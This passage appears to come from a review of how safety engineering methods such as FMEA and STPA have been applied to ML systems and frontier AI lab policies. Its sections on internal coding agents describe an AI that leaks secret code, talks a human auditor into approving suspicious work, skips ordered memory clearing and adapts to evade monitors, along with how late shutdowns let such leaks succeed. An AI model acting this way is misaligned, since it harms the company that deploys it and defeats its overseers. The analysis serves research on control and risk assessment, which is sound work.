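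Participants also wondered how either method could be applied to a system with no defined application, or with a great many. Bloomfield and Rushby conceded much the same difficulty two years later. The participants had noticed it on their own after five minutes' instruction, which suggests that it is a real problem and not an excuse.

Another researcher said that some ethical risks were so uncertain that nobody could tell whether they were 10% or 90% likely. Such uncertainty would badly distort FMEA's results, because raising the occurrence score from 1 to 9 multiplies the risk priority number by nine. STPA needs no such estimate, but it was less familiar, and participants wanted concrete evidence that it worked before their companies reorganised around it. Mylius has since applied it to frontier AI. The participants also ran out of time to comment properly on STPA's last step, which revealed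 the pharmacy's unread complaints, so they judged STPA without much of what makes it useful.

Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society. An analyst could use FMEA or STPA to slightly improve the safety of a program that guesses people's gender, but this would not help someone who objects to automating the task at all.

### Launch dates and unclear duties

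Many participants' first reaction was that their companies were not ready for either method. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, and a risk assessment could delay both. One ethics analyst pointed out that the work also earned no revenue. Participants from four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews, but coverage was patchy where the reviews were voluntary.

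Responsibilities were also unclear. A product manager gave the example of a dataset used to test several products. The job of checking that it represents the right people could fall to the research team or to each product's manager. A team that found a problem might have no authority to fix it. A programme manager described colleagues who had to decide for themselves what was fair enough and worried that they would be liable if they were wrong.

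Time was also short. One participant had a month to build a dataset for adversarial testing, which meant trying to guess all the keywords that might make the model go wrong. Aircraft makers have employed safety engineers for decades, but another participant, a product manager, thought FMEA and STPA were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that AI companies would have to hire a new type of person.

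An STPA analyst would recognise these complaints as findings, because a team that can see a problem but cannot act on it is a controller with feedback and no control action. Drawing a control structure diagram might have helped these companies, but they would also have needed someone with the authority to act on it.

This evidence suggests that the main obstacle was organisational and that participants considered safety engineering relevant to ML. Their enthusiasm needs discounting, though, because their job was to raise risks that product teams would rather not hear about, and a respected method would strengthen their position. It is also easy to be polite about an idea when nobody is asking you to carry it out. The authors drew up the first list of candidates partly from their own contacts, then asked participants to suggest others. Four of the seven authors worked at Google, most participants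 worked for large multinational companies, and confidentiality limited what some participants could say.

The study's biggest gap is that it leaves out most of the people whose reactions matter here. Two engineers and a group of responsible-AI researchers cannot represent the people who train frontier models, and the sample was unlikely to include anyone who thinks safety engineering has nothing to offer ML.

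### Smaller and later interviews

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, reported less encouraging findings from eight half-hour interviews. Four participants worked in industry, three consulted for it, and one taught software engineering for AI. Martelaro and colleagues concluded that companies made little use of formal methods primarily because the methods did not meet the needs of today's practitioners. Rismani and colleagues summarise this conclusion as existing hazard analysis tools "cannot readily support ML systems", which puts less weight on the people using the tools.

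Some of the interviews support this. One participant had invented a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. Others said that developers changed their systems so often that an analyst who finished a review had to start again. Analysts who didn't understand an algorithm had trouble dividing the system into parts to find the source of a problem.

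But much of the evidence points to money and law. Participants said that formal hazard analysis happened mainly in regulated industries. Elsewhere, companies had little incentive to do it, and some avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them could make them culpable. One company would not pay for specialised software, so its team tracked hazards in spreadsheets. A better method would not solve these problems. Martelaro and colleagues also cite safety researchers who question how useful some hazard analysis methods are in any industry and think professionals use them mostly to comply with regulations. If that is right, the difference between an AI company and an aircraft maker may be due more to regulation than to what their engineers believe.

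A systems engineer complained that other engineers sometimes kept information from the safety team because they did not consider its members "technical enough". Another participant's team left a designer out of discussions about hazards because the designer's job title did not include AI. These are only two accounts, but in both, colleagues judged a critic by background before hearing the criticism.

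Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and Martelaro and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They approached 37 people, most of whom they knew or reached through referrals, and expected more to accept. Two of the eight asked to see the questions first so they could get approval to speak. The companies with the worst practices may well be among those whose employees did not take part.

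Three years after Rismani and colleagues' interviews, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025) still described FMEA and STPA as rarely adopted for software with ML components, and attributed this to the shortage of experienced safety engineers and the amount of labour involved. It is a position paper, so it is evidence of what informed people believed, not of how many companies used the methods.

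*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) asked people who build software on top of AI models about "AI safety". Participants consistently took the term to mean practical failures in their own products, such as hallucinations, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability. The researchers ended up using "AI failure" instead. Khlaaf and Myers West had accused AI researchers of changing the meaning of "safety". Developers were a third group using the word in yet another way, apparently with no motive beyond getting their products to work.

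ML specialists and safety engineers work together in some industries. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn (2023) interviewed people who work on safety-critical ML, including a functional safety manager, a researcher in the functional safety of driver assistance, and a data scientist. (Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering concerned with whether electronic and software controls work correctly.) The researchers deliberately sought both kinds of specialist, so the sample cannot show how often they work together. It does show that "ML" is too broad a label for one side of the dispute, since someone who trains a car's vision system may work alongside a safety engineer.

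No later interview study appears to have explained FMEA or STPA to people who train frontier models and asked what they thought.

### The charge of insularity

Safety engineers counter that AI researchers ignore what other fields already know. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested one version of this charge by comparing real failures with three problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The 2016 paper had drawn on 170 papers to list ways ML systems might cause accidents.

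One problem is "safe exploration", or how a system can learn by trying things without doing damage. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone. Uber had a way for managers to review how operators behaved and warn them, but the managers rarely used it. US accident investigators gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause, whereas an AI researcher might classify the crash as a system left without supervision and design for that case.

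Another problem, "scalable oversight", arises when it is impractical to check a system's work often enough, so developers train it on a substitute for the real goal. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law blocked access to patients' records, so Watson relied on official guidelines and published studies. Then regulators approved a new drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. More oversight of the training would not have supplied the missing records. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks suit ML better than others, and point to IBM's more successful work on genetic data.

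They conclude that investigators seldom blame such failures on a technical malfunction alone, and that AI researchers pay too little attention to implementation, maintenance and the people around a system. The Uber case supports them well. However, they chose the cases themselves, and a handful of cases cannot show what proportion of AI accidents the 2016 list would miss. They also did not count how many of its 170 papers came from safety engineering, which would have been informative.

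In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation of how a field could become closed. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, that grew out of effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and the study of existential risk. Its members recruit and persuade one another through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The paper describes this community from the inside and deliberately does not examine neighbouring ones in depth, so it cannot show how separate the community is from safety engineering.

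AI safety researchers may be insular in general, not just toward engineers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from within ML itself. Researchers who study language processing said that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, tended to "reinvent" existing methods because they did not engage with mainstream academic conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at such conferences. They answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write ML papers, or were too busy. Researchers who do not engage with conferences in their own field are unlikely to read safety engineering journals. This is a much less insulting explanation than contempt for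 engineers, but it could leave them knowing just as little about safety engineering.

Transformer relies on a selection of interviews, and its main funder also funds a lot of AI safety research. If anything, that funding should have made its coverage less critical.

### What researchers have counted

Insularity can be measured. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, took about 77,000 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and sorted their 3.1 million citations into 23 fields of study. They summarised the result in an index of diversity:

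1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₂₃²)

Each *p* is the share of citations that goes to one field. A body of work that cites only one field scores 0. One with 80% of its citations to computer science and 20% to linguistics scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. The score for NLP fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, a record low. Computer science received about four fifths of the citations, and linguistics received less than 8%.

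So at least one part of ML became more inward-looking as it grew. But the 23 fields are as broad as medicine and engineering, and safety engineering is not one of them. No published study appears to have counted how often papers on ML or AI safety cite safety engineering, or how often safety engineering papers cite them.

Researchers have measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, a field concerned with fairness, accountability and the harm that AI does now. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. About half would have been if people who wrote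 only on safety and people who wrote only on ethics had paired up at random.

The divide is real, but some of the supporting figures are less striking than they look. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of those 4,564 authors as mixed because their papers used vocabulary from both sides. They also conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody.

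Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the two camps write about. They used software to represent the meaning of each title and abstract from 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers as a list of numbers. By this measure, the two sets of papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers have moved towards the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that part of the recent change may only come from AI tools that make abstracts sound the same. The two studies are compatible, since people can take up each other's subjects without writing a paper together.

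Both studies measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, so neither can show how divided ML is from safety engineering. None of the twelve conferences is a safety engineering conference. The papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected come from two ethics conferences, an earlier review, and AI labs, institutes and individual researchers in AI safety. Most work by engineers such as Leveson or Rushby would be missing from both samples. The critics who draw on safety engineering are also split between the two groups. Khlaaf and Dobbe are closer to the ethics researchers, and Rogero is closer to the AI safety researchers.

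### The distance to safety engineering

One review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), did address the older discipline directly, arguing that AI safety research is a natural extension of traditional work on the safety of technology. For example, research on keeping a learning agent within limits mirrors control theory, and research on resisting attacks mirrors cybersecurity. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, selected from 2,783 candidates they found by searching two databases in November 2023 and then following references.

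Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence is a similarity between methods, which does not show that either group borrowed from the other. Two groups can arrive at similar methods because they face similar problems, as an engineer who complains that AI researchers are reinventing the wheel would expect. They may also have missed some real contact because of how they selected papers. They left out papers that apply only to one use of AI, such as railway signalling or electricity grids, where safety engineers are most likely to be involved. They also left out forums such as LessWrong, where some of the scepticism about safety engineering appeared.

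The largest group of papers in the review concerns noisy data and unusual inputs, for example how to keep a classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. The review compares this work to reliability engineering. But reliability is not the same as safety, as Leveson's water tank showed, so Dobbe could cite the same finding as evidence for the original complaint.

Measuring the gap between the two fields first requires deciding where one ends. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses the view that AI safety is a technical branch of safety engineering. Much of the technical work fits that description, but the definition excludes other projects that AI safety researchers pursue. Under that definition, a citation from an AI safety paper to Leveson would count as a citation within one field.

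In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) compares alignment research with aviation and nuclear power, and argues that alignment researchers should adopt standards of evidence closer to those fields'. The paper also reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim.

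With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be anywhere from zero to about 28%. Navaie, who is proposing a code to correct the problem, also classified all the papers. The test is harsh because other people usually replicate a result after it is published. Navaie did not apply the same test to ten safety engineering papers. They might not do much better, since the independent check in aviation is mostly a regulator examining the aircraft, not another researcher replicating a journal article. A fuller study is under way, with at least 30 papers and a second person to classify them.

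It would not be hard to count citations directly, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their data, which includes the 1,780 AI safety papers. A researcher could look up each paper's references and count those to safety engineering journals, conferences and standards. The total would mean little without a comparison, such as how often papers on robotics or self-driving cars cite the same literature. It would also be worth counting how often safety engineers who write about AI cite recent ML research, since those who don't read it are open to the same criticism.

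A citation count could still overstate how well AI researchers understood safety engineering, since Feakins and colleagues object that some who cited the assurance literature misread it. It could also understate the field's influence. Feakins and colleagues report that the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both draw on Clymer and colleagues to define safety cases. A citation study would record these as references to AI research, although the idea is much older.

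## Trials of hazard analysis on AI systems

Several teams, including one inside OpenAI, have tested whether safety engineers' methods work on learned systems. Citation counts can't show this, though they can show whether AI researchers read the engineers' work.

### A hazard table for Codex

Codex was an OpenAI language model trained on public code to write programs from plain-English descriptions. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out how they looked for the hazards of offering it to users. Heidy Khlaaf later became one of the labs' sharper critics. Joshua Achiam, a co-author, had recommended Leveson's book to Rohin Shah.

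The team began by testing what Codex could do, because nobody knew its abilities and failures the way an engineer assessing a pump already knows roughly what pumps do and how they break. They gave it increasingly difficult programming tasks. It could often keep track of two or three variables that depended on one another, but it struggled with four or more, and it did badly at programs whose parts run at the same time. The team used these results to judge how likely each hazard was.

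The team then rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The letters follow a US military standard, but the team wrote new definitions of severity because the existing ones did not cover harms such as discrimination or radicalisation. The number and letter together determine what managers should do, as in these three examples from the paper.

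| Hazard | Before controls | Some of the controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile group uses Codex to help build a weapons system | 1E: acceptable with management review | Limit how much each user can request | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias, such as a program that assumes everyone is male or female | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Usage rules, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
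| Codex continues a programmer's buggy code with more bugs | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Automatic code checks, documented limitations | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |

In the hazard analysis, the everyday bug ranks as more urgent than the weapon, because Codex was too weak to design a weapon. A test for dangerous capabilities alone would have cleared Codex on the weapon and would not have covered the bug.

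The first row has a problem, though, because the controls reduce the severity from 1 to 3 and do not change the likelihood. Limiting requests may stop some people from finishing a weapon, but it does not make a finished weapon less deadly, so an assessor would expect the likelihood to change rather than the severity. The likelihood was already rated E, the lowest letter, which may be why it stayed the same. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that it was not yet known how much each control would reduce the risk. They also assigned the likelihood ratings by judgement, since they often lacked the data for a numerical probability.

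Much of the rest of their list concerns people. Programmers might trust Codex too much and stop checking its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". They suggested highlighting the generated code and adding short delays so that users would read it. They also listed insecure code, lost jobs and breaches of export law.

The team did not compare its list with one from another method. A separate group of researchers found evidence for one hazard when they tested GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, and it suggested insecure code. The paper recommends controls but does not record which ones OpenAI adopted, so it is harder to say whether the company changed anything as a result of the analysis. OpenAI's main paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), contains a shorter hazard analysis that cites Leveson, and states that work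 on deploying the product informed some of the findings. The product team may well have learned from the analysts in turn, but neither paper documents this.

OpenAI does not appear to have kept the Codex hazard analysis method in its later safety policy. The policy was among the frameworks in which Mylius found no structured search for hazards in 2025, only mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. This does not rule out hazard tables for particular models, which could appear in system cards instead. The labs did adopt capability tests, the first half of the Codex method, as standard practice.

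### A shutdown that comes too late

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario in which a company uses an AI agent internally to write code and run experiments. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, and fears that it will send secret code to outsiders. The scenario came from a sketch of a safety case that Tomek Korbak, Buck Shlegeris and others had published earlier in 2025, so Mylius could compare the results with an existing argument about the same system.

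The control structure includes the employee who gives the agent tasks, the agent, two monitors (a weaker model and a second copy of the agent), a human auditor, an automatic code review, and a "blue team" of staff who maintain the safeguards. Each model is a single box on the diagram. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on one of each. The table follows one control action through the analysis.

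| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses secret code or research |
| Hazard | The agent sends sensitive data to someone outside |
| Control action | The blue team shuts down the agent |
| Unsafe control action | The blue team delays the shutdown after the agent has tried to send data out |
| Scenario | The company is under commercial pressure to finish urgent research |
| Causes | Security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers, the blue team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and managers underestimate the damage |

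Asking STPA's standard questions about the shutdown revealed the delay. The blue team might never shut the agent down, shut it down without cause, act late, or leave it off for too long. An obvious remedy for the delay is to name someone who can stop the agent without the research managers' consent.

This loop is the same whether the agent leaks data by mistake or on purpose, but other scenarios in the study involve an adversary. In one, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work. Mylius attributes this to a design that lets the agent address the auditor and to the assumption that nobody can manipulate the auditor. In another, the software tells the agent to clear its memory between tasks, but nobody checks that it has done so. An STPA diagram can therefore include Shlegeris's hostile model, although it can't show how clever that model would be.

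According to Mylius, the analysis made explicit several causes that the safety case should address. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it would be a little unfair to fault it for leaving them out. Anyone who has worked in an office knows that deadlines delay unpopular decisions, but experts often leave out what everybody knows, so a method that makes them write it down is useful.

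No second team listed the dangers in the same scenario without using STPA, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from the analyst. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The reviewers were well placed to object, although reviewing an analysis is easier than repeating it. Benjamin Hilton, who supervised the project, had co-written the safety case sketch, and John Thomas, who gave feedback, wrote the standard STPA handbook with Leveson.

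No AI developer took part. Mylius proposed that a developer run a pilot in which one or two people would analyse a real system, record how long it took, and compare the hazards they found with those the company already knew about. Google had done something similar for its online services. Two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months and found defects. Catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is better evidence than a list of imagined failures, because the incidents had happened. However, it concerns the reliability of online services, not what a frontier model might do, and Thomas co-wrote the account.

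### Three methods and a lab's public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) also analysed an internal coding agent, at an imaginary lab based on real labs' public documents. Their STPA also identified the late shutdown, though not independently, since they had read Mylius's study and thanked Mylius for comments.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), one of two additional methods that were new to the argument, checks whether a written plan for a system specifies who is responsible for what. It found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. A lab may have such a person without having said so, and an outsider can't check.

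Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ways that ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident when nothing has broken. In one of the four patterns that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before reading the code, and then checks that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. In another, the lab upgrades the agent overnight while the monitoring software is still tuned to the old version. Capability evaluations would not reveal either problem, since both concern how a lab uses a model.

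They also report two failures, which makes their successes easier to believe. They dropped one FRAM pattern because the lab's safeguards made it unrealistic, and another because it was ordinary software quality management. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitors breaks that assumption, so Shlegeris's objection holds for this method.

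Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which can bias what the analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models in this way and lists hazards such as unlogged requests to the model.

In 2024, modellers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for some of their work on loss of control, according to a 2026 essay named after her book, *Engineering a Safer World*. The essay adds that AI differs from other things people control because it can act on its controllers, for example through propaganda or lobbying. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) built a set of prompts to help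 analysts find causes of lost control in present-day systems. They call it an open question whether the approach would work for AGI or superintelligence, and note that there can be no evidence yet.

### Image generators and the inside of the model

Some of the researchers who had given practitioners five-minute explanations of FMEA and STPA later used both methods themselves. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied them to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The team examined how developers prepare the training data, how developers combine the model with filters in a product, and how a film-maker might use the product to draw storyboards. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. To inform the analyses, the team held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who built, evaluated or managed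 such models.

They report more than 50 possible failures and hazards. Many were familiar, such as a filter that lets sexual images into the training data. Others were new as far as they knew. For instance, a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Such words often start in marginalised groups, so the model might fail to recognise words that members of those groups use. Both methods revealed this problem. STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

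Using two methods on one system allows a limited comparison, but the same person led both, so anything learned from one could influence the other. There was also no comparison with a team that used neither. Rismani and colleagues checked their results by looking for them in published work. A match suggests that the methods can recover known problems, although the analysts presumably knew about many of them already. If a problem has no match, it is new but not necessarily real. Running a list of recent slang through a real filter would be an easy way to test the filter problem.

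No one on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the team describes the analyses as a proof of concept. Four of the six authors worked at Google, and the lead author's internship there helped pay for the research, but the team does not report that Google changed a product because of it.

They did all this without detailed information about the model. They left out its architecture because it was hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure. Shah had correctly said the same about neural networks in general, but there were still more than 50 possible problems outside the architecture.

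Engineers who work on vehicles and robots have met the same limit. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All of them treated the learned component as a single box, and only two examined the system's development as well as its operation. Seventeen modified STPA or combined it with another method, so those engineers did not assume that the standard method would fit.

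Qi and colleagues consider it a defect to draw the network as a single box, since a failure may originate in the training data or in a particular layer. Their version, DeepSTPA, adds both to the diagram. They compared it with an earlier STPA of automatic emergency braking, mainly on how much more of the system it covered, because an analyst who examines more control actions should find more hazards. This measure is reasonable, but it does not show whether the extra hazards matter. Adding a layer to the diagram also does not give anyone a way to control it.

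### From hazards to rates

An analyst needs one credible path to harm to list a hazard, but must know how often each step on that path happens to say how often the harm will happen. Engineers can get those frequencies from records of similar equipment, from tests that resemble real use, or from a causal model that combines the known failure rates of the parts.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes one such model, the fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a plant loses its cooling if the power fails or if both of its pumps fail. If the chance of a power failure is 1 in 1,000 and each pump has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing the cooling is about 0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01), or 1.1 in 1,000. This estimate is only as good as the failure rates used, but for pumps such rates exist.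 By contrast, according to the paper, work on AI catastrophes usually conveys uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios.

Cybercrime is a promising place to try for numbers, because criminals were attacking computers long before AI could help them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Most of the lead authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. For each kind of attack they estimated

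expected yearly harm = *N* × *A* × *p* × *D*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage when it does. To take an invented case, 100 gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage each time, cause $20 million of harm. If AI raises each of the four numbers by a fifth, the harm rises to about $41 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so four estimates that are each 20% too high also double the answer.

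The team took its numbers for attacks without AI from threat reports, government and police data, and case studies, and an expert reviewed each risk model. To estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts considered hacking exercises from two standard tests of AI models and estimated how an AI able to solve each one would change each part of the calculation. They then discussed and revised their estimates. This process required dozens of estimates from each expert, so for the other eight kinds of attack the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. One human expert looked through its estimates for implausible values.

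With the AI available in October 2025, the expected harm rose in seven of the nine cases, most of all for phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall was probably an artefact, because the language model tended to replace very uneven ranges with narrow ones. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 1 in 20 chance of costing $50 million, which makes the average about $3.5 million. Replacing this range with a narrow one around $1 million cuts the average by more than two thirds, even though the attacks are no less dangerous.

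The human experts and the language model can be compared only for ransomware against small companies. They gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Over the whole calculation, the humans' estimate of the extra risk could be more than ten times the model's. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for a world without AI and gave a figure for a world with AI that was only a third as large.

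Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagreed. This is a good reason, since "5%" is much easier to dispute than "serious". But agreement among experts would not show that the estimates were right, because the team had no data on how crime changes when AI reaches a given test score.

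The estimates also leave out the residual risk after all safeguards, which Joe Rogero had asked the labs for. Murray and colleagues instead assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not improve. Rogero was one of their reviewers, and John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, was among the advisers and reviewers for the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Neither role implies endorsement, but both show safety engineers and AI risk researchers working on the same problem. The study does not report that any AI developer used the results.

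Carlucci and colleagues considered a similar calculation for loss of control and decided they could not do it. There is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are still immature. They declined even to rank their hazards, because scores based on public documents would look more precise than they were. Evidence on how well controls work is also "severely limited", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

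*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines a set of quick tests into a single score. The score has a correlation of 0.84 with how often models fail in longer simulations, where they pursue harmful goals while avoiding monitoring. It could help a lab decide which of two models needs more attention, but it does not give a real-world failure rate, because the correlation would be the same if every model failed ten times as often outside the simulations as inside them.

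A valve manufacturer can collect ten years of records because the valve stays the same, but a lab may replace its model within months, and the old model's record may be of little use in assessing the new one.

Still, a lab could measure some of the rates that matter. To estimate the danger of a late shutdown, it would need to know how often the agent tries to send data out, how often the monitor detects this, and how long staff take to respond. The first is very hard to find out, but the lab can measure the other two by staging attempts without warning staff, as in a fire drill. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors should see figures for the delay between an alert and the response. They also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is adequate given how quickly an agent can act. If the agent needs only ten minutes to copy a file, a shutdown after 30 minutes will always come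 too late, so the lab can tell that the delay is too long without estimating any probabilities.

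## What lab policies and official reports adopted, reworded or left out

If a lab adopts an idea from safety engineering, its published policies should eventually show it. Such policies are imperfect evidence, because a company can promise more than it does or do things it never writes down. But they are public and dated, and critics have compared them with other industries' practice since the month after the first one appeared.

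### The dispute of 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below, and committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. ARC Evals, now METR, was urging other companies to adopt similar policies.

In October 2023, Simeon Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* compared these policies with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation. Campos had spent four to six months studying the safety standards of dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months on committees writing AI standards, but was not a career safety engineer. Campos reported that risk managers from industries such as medical devices considered ISO 31000 extremely weak.

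As Campos describes it, an organisation usually first decides how much risk it will accept, then searches for risks and estimates how likely and severe they are. It reduces them until they fall within the limit, continues to monitor them, and reports to the people exposed. Campos thought the scaling policies had skipped to monitoring. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is a good way to monitor a known risk but a poor substitute for identifying the risks.

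Campos mainly complained that the thresholds were vague. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a model at the third level, ASL-3, could survive on its own in the real world. Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If a lab calls an event unlikely and it happens, nobody can tell whether the lab assessed the risk badly or had bad luck. ARC Evals had suggested a threshold for biological weapons at which a model made most people with a life sciences degree as capable as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them.

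Campos also objected that the policies included no process for finding risks nobody had thought of, and that ARC Evals offered companies a "white knight clause", as Campos called it. This clause let a company go ahead with a dangerous model if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise build one first. Campos replied that every AI company thinks it is one of the good ones. Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

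Some of the post's evidence was weak. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%. This was a poll of acquaintances with no published method, though the post's point about "unlikely" doesn't depend on it.

Alignment researchers defended the policies mostly on political grounds. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), argued that even Anthropic's preliminary policy reduced risk, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if they weren't ready in time. Christiano did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation. A commenter on Campos's post agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but was frustrated that the post dwelt on their shortcomings. The commenter thought the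 important question was whether writing such policies into law would make better laws easier to pass later, and expected it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new chances.

Holden Karnofsky, another defender, called the policies "a robustly good compromise" with people who held different views. Campos answered that the strong pushback showed otherwise, and that the compromise was really with people more optimistic than Karnofsky.

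The disagreement was over whether a weak policy is a first step or a distraction. The commenter did not dispute the comparison with ISO 31000 or suggest that risk management fails for neural networks. Campos was also not alone in demanding clearer thresholds. The think tank IAPS compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, and its *Responsible Scaling* put verifiable risk thresholds among the top recommendations.

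Campos doubted that companies would raise their ambitions over time, and asked for an example of an industry that had done so within five years. Three years later, Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and OpenAI has rewritten its own, so readers can check how much the policies have improved.

### The engineers' demands and the current wording

On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, effective from July 2026, as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but the company has published several additions and promised a revision. The table compares the wording of these documents with what the engineers asked for.

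| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | State the "criteria for determining which catastrophic risks" to assess | Maintain a threat model in each tracked area |
| Numerical risk threshold | None: make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | None: "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Residual risk | Analyse "remaining absolute risk" for each threat model | Publish reports on how well safeguards work |
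| Safety case | Set out claims and reasoning in Risk Reports | An "aspirational north star" for training |
| Independent challenge | Outside review, compulsory in some cases | An intention to involve external organisations |
| Monitoring in use | Report changes in safeguards since the last Risk Report | Watch training and internal use, and pause if an alarm stays unexplained |

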